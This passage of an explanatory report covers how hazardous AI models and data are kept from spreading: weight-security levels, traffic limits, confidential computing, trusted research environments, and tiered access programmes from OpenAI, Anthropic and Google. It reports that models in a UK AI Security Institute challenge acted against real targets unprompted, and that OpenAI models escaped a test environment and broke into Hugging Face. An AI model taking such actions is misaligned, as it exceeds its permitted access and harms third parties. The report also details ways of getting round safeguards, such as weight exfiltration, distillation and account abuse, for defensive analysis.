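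The model assumes that holders make independent errors and have no self-interest in releasing, and both assumptions are probably wrong for AI companies. If the companies all rely on the same tests and experts, their errors are not independent, which would make the numbers in the table too high. But companies also earn money and prestige from releases, which would make the numbers too low.

One of the three kinds of remedy that Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for holders to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Sharing may be dangerous if the evidence is hazardous, and the holders may still disagree afterwards.

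A holder can also correct for the curse on its own by supposing that its estimate of the release's value is the highest among all holders, and releasing only if the expected value is still positive. In an example where good and bad releases are equally common, each of four holders should release only if its estimate is at least about 1. This reduces the chance of a wrong release at a true value of −1 from 50% to 9%, but it also reduces the chance of a release with a true value of +1 from almost certain to 94%. To make this correction, holders need some idea of how many others could act, which is difficult when nobody knows who has a copy.

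The third remedy is for holders to keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for instance by majority vote. If five holders vote on the release worth −1, they wrongly approve it 3% of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they had discussed its safety. They settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

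Following the law can also work, but national laws may just recreate the problem between countries. If each country decides for itself whether developers may publish a model's weights, developers in the most permissive country can release them to the whole world. Voting also fails if a holder refuses to accept the result.

The main objection is that collective caution also blocks useful releases. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle would have made history go better. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, raises the same objection.

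They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They also argue that earlier societies often deferred too much to authority. If so, the curse could have moved those societies closer to the right amount of independent action without being good in general.

The historical argument is fairly strong for ordinary research and for most open models. It is weaker for files that could contribute to a pandemic, because a group that wrongly withholds a file can usually release it later, but nobody can undo a wrong release. Its strength also depends on the decision rule. If all five holders had to agree, a release worth +1 would fail 58% of the time, compared with only 3% under a majority vote. So the argument counts heavily against giving every holder a veto, but much less against making decisions together.

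### Documented leaks

The best-known leak of model weights involved LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks someone had posted the files publicly. Meta could not get them all back. The models were weak by today's standards, and Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, that July. The case therefore provides little evidence about how much damage a leak can do, but it does show how quickly restricted downloads can fail when many outsiders receive copies.

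No leak of the full weights of a model restricted for its cyber or biological capabilities seems to have become public by November 2026, but unauthorised use of such a model has been reported. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and limited it to a group of more than 40 technology companies, according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and an anonymous source, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day. They used it regularly afterwards, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

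Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors. It had found no sign of a breach beyond the vendor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. VKTR reported that in late April Anthropic had still not confirmed whether it had cut off the group's access.

If the report is right, it suggests that 1% a year is far too low for hosted access. With 40 companies at 1% each, the chance of an incident on a given day would be about one in 900, and the reported one happened on the first day. A single case can't establish a rate, and a launch attracts unusual attention, but the count of 40 was probably also too low because it left out vendors and their staff. The group had only hosted access, which Anthropic could at least revoke.

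Criminals are selling unauthorised access to models that are open to the public. Google's threat researchers found access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models on sale at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account, so closing accounts one at a time may not stop a determined buyer. LB.ua adds that more companies want to run customised models on their own servers, which will then need protection too.

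## Protected zones where models and data are used but not copied

In a protected zone, users bring their questions or programs to a file and take away only the results, so they never become holders. An arrangement counts as a protected zone if it passes three tests:

- The asset stays inside. Users can work with the weights or data but cannot take a copy.
- The operator controls entry. It knows who is using the asset and can remove them.
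- The operator checks what leaves. A person or a program can stop a result before the user receives it.

A password alone doesn't create a protected zone, because it controls who gets in but not whether they can copy the files. Meta's application process for LLaMA had the same limitation, since approved researchers received the files. Export controls don't make a country a protected zone, because people inside it can still copy a file as often as they like, even if the law may forbid sending it abroad. A protected zone can admit users from other countries, because only the results cross the border.

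### Security levels for model weights

Developers already protect weights with layers of security, including guarded data centres and limits on outgoing traffic. Chips that keep weights encrypted until the moment of use are on sale, but they don't yet meet the strictest requirements. Weights that work only on particular chips are still a research proposal.

The first step is to keep the weights in as few places as possible. In the talk *Security*, one of the drafters of an AI security standard said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops but were increasingly confining them to data centres.

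RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed more than 30 experts and produced a common scale for the security of model weights. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | access controls and logs |
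| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort | weights only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by several people |
| SL4 | most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encrypted computation |
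| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network for weights not in production use; supervised access for everyone |

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

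The newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which may be slightly generous. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, but in February 2026 Anthropic excluded from its security target any insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process weights. It also excluded states using new kinds of attack. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic held by August that no leading developer could reliably stop such states.

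The most detailed plan for reaching SL5 is a draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard would put a developer's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", still more isolated parts of that network that run only tested and signed code. Staff would enter the buildings through double doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them, and could not bring in wireless devices.

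Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach this level within six months of deciding to. They concentrate on buildings and chips because these take years to plan. They are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

Anthropic has become more optimistic about isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted that they would be feasible within one to two years. In October Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation slows work down, and that it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put little effort into corresponding physical security, so these prototypes are still far from SL5.

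Even a perfect enclave would protect only the weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), the techniques that make a model better are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a person can reveal some of them in a brief conversation.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Because model weights are large, the operator can cap how fast data leaves the computers that hold them, so that a theft takes long enough for someone to notice.

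The time needed to steal a file over a network is its size divided by the connection speed. A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so sending it takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second. A thief could also compress model weights before sending them, with some loss of quality.

| Speed of outgoing traffic | 2 TB (one byte per weight) | 0.5 TB (a quarter of a byte per weight) |
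|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

These times assume the thief uses the whole connection, which would be conspicuous. A thief who used only a tenth of the 10-megabit limit to blend in with ordinary traffic would need 185 days to copy the full file.

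Whether a limit on outgoing data is practical depends on how many people use the model. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words and take up about four bytes each. A limit of 10 megabits a second therefore allows about 310,000 tokens a second, enough for about 6,000 people who each receive 50 tokens a second. That would suit a developer's own research staff. A public service answering a million people at once would need 1.6 gigabits a second, and at that speed someone could copy out the weights in under three hours.

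The developer could split the service into 160 clusters of machines, each with its own copy of the weights and its own 10-megabit limit. A thief who broke into one cluster would again need 18.5 days to copy the weights, but one who broke into all 160 could take a different piece from each and finish in under three hours. If the clusters run the same software, the same flaw might let a thief into all of them.

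RAND's experts disagreed strongly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work. Judging by the arithmetic, both groups could be right, but about different services.

*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025, when it strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the limits preliminary, and at that stage they mainly helped its security systems notice and block unusual traffic. It hopes eventually to set them so low that a thief who had broken through most of its other defences would still struggle to finish the theft before being detected. Anthropic gave no figure for the limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

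Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the limit in hardware, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software. Larger transfers would have to be made on encrypted drives. This could be a serious problem for developers that train one model across several data centres, because the sites constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one delivery of drives a day, but call the idea speculative.

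A limit on traffic also doesn't protect small files. The smallpox genome is about 186,000 letters long and would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second connection in 0.15 seconds. To keep a file of that size inside, an operator has to check the content of outgoing data as well as the amount.

### Encrypted computation and chip-bound weights

Encryption can protect weights in storage and on the way to a data centre, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. At that point, someone who controls the server may be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the chip keep the decrypted weights in memory that the rest of the server cannot read. In outline, it works like this:

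1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The owner of the weights verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it has approved. This check is called attestation.
4. If they match, the owner sends the key to the weights in a form that only this chip can read.
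5. The chip decrypts the weights in its protected memory and encrypts any confidential data before the rest of the server can reach it.

If protected zones worked perfectly, a cloud company or a customer could run a model on its own machines without being able to read the weights. It would have an encrypted file but would not, for practical purposes, hold a copy of the model. A developer could then offer its model to a client whose data must stay on its premises, without trusting the client's staff with the weights.

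Current chips can't fully prevent models and data from being copied out of a protected zone. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a separate protected processor to isolate their memory, so the accelerator does not control its own protection. Manufacturers also don't promise that their chips will withstand physical tampering, which is a large gap if the person to guard against owns the building where the chips are kept. Attackers might also combine individually permitted operations. For example, one approved program might copy weights into a temporary store, and another might send out the store's contents.

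RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but RAND did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024. Progress since then seems slow for the most demanding uses. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), a study of whether the company could use the technique throughout a model's development was only a candidate project in February 2026.

A more ambitious idea is to create weights that work only on particular chips, so that a stolen file would be useless elsewhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives this idea its lowest rating for technological readiness, meaning that no working prototype exists. Encrypting the weights for certain chips would not be enough, because a thief who captured the decrypted version could run it anywhere. The model would have to depend on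 some feature of the chip that a thief could not imitate in software.

### Trusted research environments

Statisticians and medical researchers have about two decades of experience with protected zones for data. In a trusted research environment, researchers send their code to the data and receive only reviewed results. The biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu and her co-authors have proposed limiting access to a small share of pathogen data. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, trusted research environments could keep that data available for research.

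Many of these environments follow the Five Safes, a set of questions that the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: will these researchers follow the rules?
- Safe settings: does the environment prevent unauthorised use and copying?
- Safe data: how much harm could the data do, and can the operator reduce it, for example by removing names?
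- Safe outputs: could the results reveal something that should stay inside?

Four of the questions correspond to the tests for a protected zone. The additional question, about safe data, is how bad things would be if every other control failed.

OpenSAFELY, which researchers at Oxford and their partners built during the COVID-19 pandemic, is among the strictest examples. It covers the family doctors' records of about 58 million people in England. The records stay in the data centres of the companies that already store them for doctors. A study goes through these steps:

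1. A researcher applies with a description of the project and waits for approval.
2. The researcher writes the analysis on an ordinary computer, using made-up records in the same format as the real ones.
3. OpenSAFELY runs the code on the real records. The researcher never sees an individual patient's record, and the public can see a log of what ran.
4. The results go to a restricted area, where the researcher can view them but not copy them.
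5. The researcher asks for particular tables or charts, having removed small counts and rounded the rest.
6. Two trained reviewers check each one before releasing it.

This method can support large studies, including an early one that used the records of 17 million adults to work out who was most likely to die of COVID-19. Its drawbacks are mostly delay and inconvenience. Researchers cannot browse the data, and they may not discover that their code fails until it runs on the real records. Staff also have to review every release, so the work grows with the number of studies.

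The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) chose a lighter approach for All of Us, a research programme with health data from hundreds of thousands of Americans and more than 400,000 whole genomes. Approved researchers can look at individual records in an online workbench, with names and other direct identifiers removed. Their institution must sign an agreement, and they must verify their identity and complete training, but they don't need approval for each project. They get some free computing credit, then pay for what they use.

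All of Us forbids researchers to download individual records or to publish figures about groups of 20 or fewer participants. It largely trusts them to comply and watches for unusually large downloads. This scales much better than having two people review every table, but a dishonest researcher could probably get a small amount of data out. That risk may be acceptable for a health survey, but it is much less so for a dataset in which one short sequence is dangerous.

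Reviewers can also approve a result that reveals too much. One table might show that 12 people in a village have a disease and another that 11 people under 90 do. Each looks harmless, but together they reveal the diagnosis of someone aged 90 or over. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that anyone with a person's DNA profile could work out from the published averages of a genetic study whether that person had taken part. The NIH had considered such averages safe to publish, and it withdrew them from open access that year.

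In a medical study, the sensitive information is usually in the individual records, but with pathogen data the general finding may itself be dangerous. A statement that a certain mutation helps a virus spread between mammals would pass a privacy review because it reveals nothing about any patient. An environment for hazardous data would therefore need reviewers who understand the biology, as well as rules about which findings may leave.

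### Models trained inside a zone

Reviewing what leaves a protected zone is harder when the result is a trained model. Suppose a laboratory trains a model in the zone on data linking viral mutations to disease, then asks to take the weights out. The weights would carry what the model learned from the data, even if the data itself stayed inside. Reviewers cannot check billions of weights by reading them, as they could with a table of results.

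Some evidence suggests that the data matters this much. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the Evo and ESM teams found that leaving out certain data, such as the genomes of viruses that infect humans, made these two families of biological models much worse at dangerous tasks. If leaving the data out removes an ability, a model trained on that data probably has that ability.

Differential privacy, a technique from privacy research, adds noise during training so that the finished model reveals very little about any single record. It is less useful for hazardous data because it is designed to preserve general patterns, which are often what needs to be kept secret. Testing the model before release is more relevant, although testers find only the abilities they think to look for.

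The safest rule is to treat the trained model as another copy of the data. The model stays in the zone, and people outside send it questions. An operator might make an exception for a narrow model, such as one that only flags suspicious DNA orders, but would first have to show that nobody can use it to design sequences that escape detection.

### Hosted access as a protected zone

Hosted access can also serve as a protected zone. Until 2020, people mostly debated whether a developer should publish a model or keep it to itself. That year, OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected customers through a programming interface without publishing the weights. The AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane described hosted access as a safety measure in a 2022 paper on "structured access".

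Shevlane argued for structured access, a middle way in which the developer uses technical limits and rules to control how users interact with a model. This is meant to let people use the model's safe capabilities but not its dangerous ones. The developer must also prevent users from modifying or reproducing the model. Barnett and colleagues, who credit the idea to Shevlane, give structured access their highest readiness rating because it faces no technical obstacle.

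Hosted access can pass all three tests because the weights stay on the provider's machines, users need an account, and classifiers can block dangerous answers. This holds only while these controls work, and Anthropic had two control failures in the same period.

In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, probably in the incident that Bloomberg reported. They could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had accessed the weights.

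The other failure was in the check on answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers that block help with biological weapons were off for about 50,000 outside contractors who rated its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. When Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept, it found no evidence of worrying misuse. That is reassuring, but the gap lasted eleven months even though Anthropic takes this risk unusually seriously.

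Even when every control works, hosted access protects the weights much better than it protects the capability. If a user asks for a working attack on a piece of software and gets one, the answer itself is harmful, even though the weights stay protected. A user can also train a second model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic considers about 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful distillation attack, provided they improve the second model's high-risk abilities. If each transcript is 5,000 tokens long, the collection is about 200 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the size of the 2-terabyte model, and would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second connection in under three minutes. Restricted models also face this risk. Anthropic (2026) disclosed one case of illicit distillation that involved its Fable or Mythos class.

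Some models can also act outside the zone, even if their weights never leave it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access. In ten of the runs, the models acted against real targets without anyone telling them to. Mythos 5, running without its normal safeguards, took 17 of the 19 actions. If a hosted model can use the internet, the operator has to check what it does there as well as the text it returns.

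### Zones built after copies have spread

A protected zone is of little use for a file that is already public, such as the smallpox genome. RAND likewise sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that its developer has published.

The value of a protected zone is less clear-cut when a limited number of people already have copies. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on half a million volunteers, let approved researchers download data for about a decade. In 2024, it made an online platform the normal way to use the data. The platform cannot retrieve the earlier downloads, and UK Biobank cannot prove that researchers have deleted them.

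The platform still protects whatever UK Biobank adds later, which may be more valuable than the old data. A zone for hazardous data could work the same way if new experiments produce more dangerous information than anyone has published so far. It would be much less useful if the old files already contained most of what an attacker needs, or if a model trained on them could predict the rest.

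## Tiered access to AI capabilities

A provider that hosts a model can give different users different levels of access. This is useful because many requests in security and biology are dual-use, meaning that the answer could help either a defender or an attacker. For example, a company may ask a model for a working attack on a flaw to check that it has fixed the flaw, and a criminal may ask for the same attack in the same words. The provider can refuse both, help both, or use tiered access, which depends on finding out who is asking.

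### What defines a tier

A provider has to settle four things for each tier:

- The capability: which model the user can reach, and for what kinds of work.
- The safeguards: which refusals and blocks the provider relaxes, and which stay in place.
- The vetting: what applicants must prove about their identity, their employer or their project.
- The conditions of use: for example, that users work only on systems they are allowed to test, don't resell their access, and let the provider keep records.

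A provider can relax safeguards for one account by switching off its classifiers, which only requires changing settings. It can also relax the model's trained refusals, but these are part of the weights, so that usually means training another version of the model.

Vetting also depends on the conditions of use, because it achieves little if a thief can take over an approved account or an approved user can sell access to strangers.

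### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer refusals on security work, and a limited set of organisations could use more permissive models. The company added more tiers on 14 April, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Applicants who gave further evidence that they were defenders could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI planned to start with a few hundred users and expand the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity*.

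By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. When OpenAI asked for a demonstration attack to check a fix, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that looks for vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the attack but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared an attack on the live site and tried it on a local test server.

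OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. Its first users, defenders of critical infrastructure, therefore got looser safeguards more than a better model. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to log in with a phishing-resistant method.

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for defensive work, without the classifiers that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives people who look for unknown flaws or carry out authorised attacks access to models that OpenAI has trained specially for security. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each option carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

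| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Turning off the classifiers barely changes the result, so the model's trained refusals alone stop nearly all such requests. Blue is more useful for ordinary defensive work that the classifiers block by mistake. The figures also measure willingness rather than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol in a separate test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributed this to shorter, less detailed reports.

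GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, but OpenAI staggered access within the Red tier, starting with a limited number of customers. These customers face additional identity and account-security requirements, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often on risky requests (Johnson, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, 2026). All Red customers are to get it over the following weeks (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). They could all use GPT-5.6-Cyber from 5 November (NDTV, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*).

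| Access in November 2026 | What the user gets | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | general models with full safeguards | no security vetting |
| Daybreak Blue | general models with looser safeguards for defence; early testing of GPT-6 Astra for some | identity check, signed declarations, hardware security key for individuals |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | the same, plus separate approval for advanced work |
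| Daybreak Red, selected customers | GPT-6 Cyber | the same, plus stricter identity and account checks |

Since 1 September, OpenAI has required every individual Daybreak account to have a hardware security key, a small device that the user needs to log in. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a page for developers, confirms that customers need separate approval for the Red models.

Approved users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. According to an OpenAI help page, they may not pass their access on to customers or build it into a product, and buying a contract does not guarantee access to the specialised models. The limits on sharing access exclude some businesses that might seem natural members, such as a small security firm that wants to offer its clients a tool running on GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access.

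None of these checks covers the model's own behaviour. An honest tester could still damage somebody else's systems if the model ignores the limits the tester sets. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, told Johnson that the company had used a simulation of that incident to train GPT-6 Cyber to leave alone anything the user has put off limits.

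### Anthropic's Glasswing and its three tiers

Anthropic began with a much smaller group in April, when it launched Project Glasswing and gave companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft access to Claude Mythos Preview (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). The project later grew from about 50 partners to about 200, and organisations had to meet Anthropic's security criteria to join (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026).

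Other security teams could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, a free program that relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic originally required members to let it retain their data. A team that passed the program's vetting still couldn't use Mythos unless it was also a Glasswing partner.

In August, Anthropic gave more defenders access to Mythos 5 by putting it into Claude Security, its security product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Because a product can in principle confine a model to a few defensive tasks, a provider can offer the product to people it would not trust with unrestricted use of the model.

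On 6 October Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who qualifies and how long reviews take, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* lists further checks.

| Access | Security work allowed | Who can get it | Vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
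| Public models | reviewing code, patching known flaws, finding flaws in one's own source code | anyone | none |
| Defense | investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | security teams, small firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | identity check; a few days |
| Red Team | authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | organisations only | company check, login that resists phishing; a few weeks |
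| Specialized | testing power grids, flight systems, interbank transfers and similar systems | a small group of verified organisations | joint review with the US government |

Glasswing partners moved straight into the Specialized tier for the models they already used. An organisation that qualifies for Red Team gets Defense access while it waits. According to an Anthropic support page, every tier now includes Mythos, and the tier determines which safeguards apply. In Daybreak, by contrast, the upper tier offers separately trained models.

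The public Fable and the restricted Mythos are versions of the same model, so the main benefit of vetting for an Anthropic customer is fewer blocked requests. But Anthropic does not offer Specialized access, the most permissive tier, through third-party platforms such as other companies' coding tools.

To test the tiers, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without membership, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 (68%). Its success rate with no safeguards was 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), so Red Team members get nearly the model's full ability on tasks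 like these. Real-time blocks still apply to some actions, such as deploying ransomware.

Four successes in 50 is a rate of 8%, which is low but could matter to someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one success 57% of the time. But the four successes may all have come from one or two easy challenges, in which case repetition would help much less. Repeated blocks would also give Anthropic a reason to look at the account.

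### Google's Fairwind Program

Google restricted access to its newest frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, when it launched in the autumn. According to Shao, Google's Fairwind Program offers Argon to vetted defenders without the usual cyber safeguards. Google had previously emphasised a small, cheap model that companies could run repeatedly over large amounts of code. That approach suits defenders with a lot of routine checking to do, while Fairwind is closer to what OpenAI and Anthropic offer for difficult work.

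### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

The most detailed public scheme for biology is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. It covers models trained on biological data, such as those that predict how proteins behave or design new ones. Many of these tools add little risk, so restricting them all would burden a lot of harmless research.

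Carter and Butchello propose four risk levels. A tool's level depends mainly on how much it could help someone misuse biology, for instance by designing a more harmful toxin or predicting which changes make a virus more dangerous. The level can rise if the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or can work across many organisms. Users must meet stricter criteria to get a copy of the full model than to get hosted access.

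| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | anyone | anyone |
| 2, low | a general model of protein or genome sequences that nobody has validated in experiments | identifiable, legitimate users | anyone |
| 3, medium | designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity, but probably doesn't work for other viruses | legitimate users with a reason to use it | identifiable, legitimate users |
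| 4, high | a model of dangerous pathogens' genomes, validated with new data on what different variants do | legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Hosting a tool lowers the vetting requirement by one level because the host keeps some control over its use. This seems right when the risk is that the tool will spread. When a single answer could be dangerous, the lower requirement is justified only to the extent that the host can block that answer.

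The checks become more demanding with each criterion:

1. To show that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the developer checks an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group.
2. To establish that the user has a reason for access, it checks their identity more thoroughly, perhaps by video call or from an official document. It also looks for a link to science, such as publications or an employer with a relevant mission.
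3. For a specific project, it checks plans and funding documents, and may contact someone else at the institution.

These checks resemble those of companies that make DNA to order, but for risky sequences those companies often also ask for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello consider lighter checks reasonable for AI models because a model's output is only information, and a user still has to make something from it. They suggest additional oversight for tools that also control laboratory robots.

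The framework also covers a model's code and training data, since withholding only the weights does little if training an equivalent model is cheap. Licences for tools at levels 3 and 4 would forbid users from sharing them. A licence deters honest users but does not stop copies from spreading, so Carter and Butchello also mention hosting that prevents downloads.

Some developers of biological AI models already offer tiered access, although partly for commercial reasons. Anyone can use a version of Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, AlphaFold 3, through a hosted service, while academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale hosts its protein model ESM3 and openly publishes a smaller version.

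Nobody can apply the framework to tools that are already public. Many such tools probably exist, because most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to share data and tools openly. Carter and Butchello therefore want developers to consider the risk before training, when they can still plan for hosting.

Many university groups can't afford to run a tiered access scheme, which requires computing, legal advice and staff to check applicants year after year. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for hosting and shared platforms so that laboratories don't each have to build their own vetting office.

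### How much vetting can achieve

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply for a tier and 20 of them are malicious. Vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Applicants | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Legitimate | 9,980 | 9,481 | 499 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,483 | 517 |

Vetting reduces the malicious share from one in 500 applicants to about one in 4,700 admitted users. But more than 96% of the people it refuses are legitimate, because legitimate applicants far outnumber malicious ones. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that somebody is dangerous, and a provider that treats it as proof will mostly accuse innocent people.

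Whether vetting is worthwhile depends on what the tier offers. The provider turns away about 28 legitimate users for each malicious one it stops. Leaving aside the cost of the checks, this is worth it if the harm an attacker would do with the model is more than 28 times the good a typical refused user would do with it. That is easy to believe of a tool that could help cause a pandemic. It is much less clear for malware analysis if attackers can get similar help from an open-weight model, which is a reason to keep the checks light on lower tiers.

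If a single attacker could cause a catastrophe, admitting even two is too many. If each of the 20 malicious applicants has an independent 10% chance of admission, the leak formula gives an 88% chance that at least one gets in. To reduce that to 5%, vetting would have to catch about 99.7% of malicious applicants. A provider could instead restrict the tier to fewer applicants, or rely on logging to catch malicious users after admission.

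Adding checks stops more malicious applicants but also refuses more legitimate ones. If a second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, the two together stop 99% of malicious applicants, so an average of 0.2 get through. They also refuse about 973 legitimate applicants, almost twice as many as the first check alone.

It is generous to assume that the checks are independent, since an attacker with genuine papers and a job at a real security firm might pass them all. An identity document establishes who someone is but doesn't reveal their intentions. Max Justicz, who runs technology at a robotics start-up and hunts for security flaws as a hobby, told TechCrunch that he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence (Fernholz, *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*). He then used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a severe flaw affecting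 Ubuntu, a widely used operating system, and reported it to the software's maintainers.

His case supports both easier and stricter vetting. A programme limited to large security companies would have excluded him, and the flaw might have remained. Malicious people with valid licences could presumably have joined just as easily, although having to give their real names would deter some of them.

### Whether restrictions leave defenders behind

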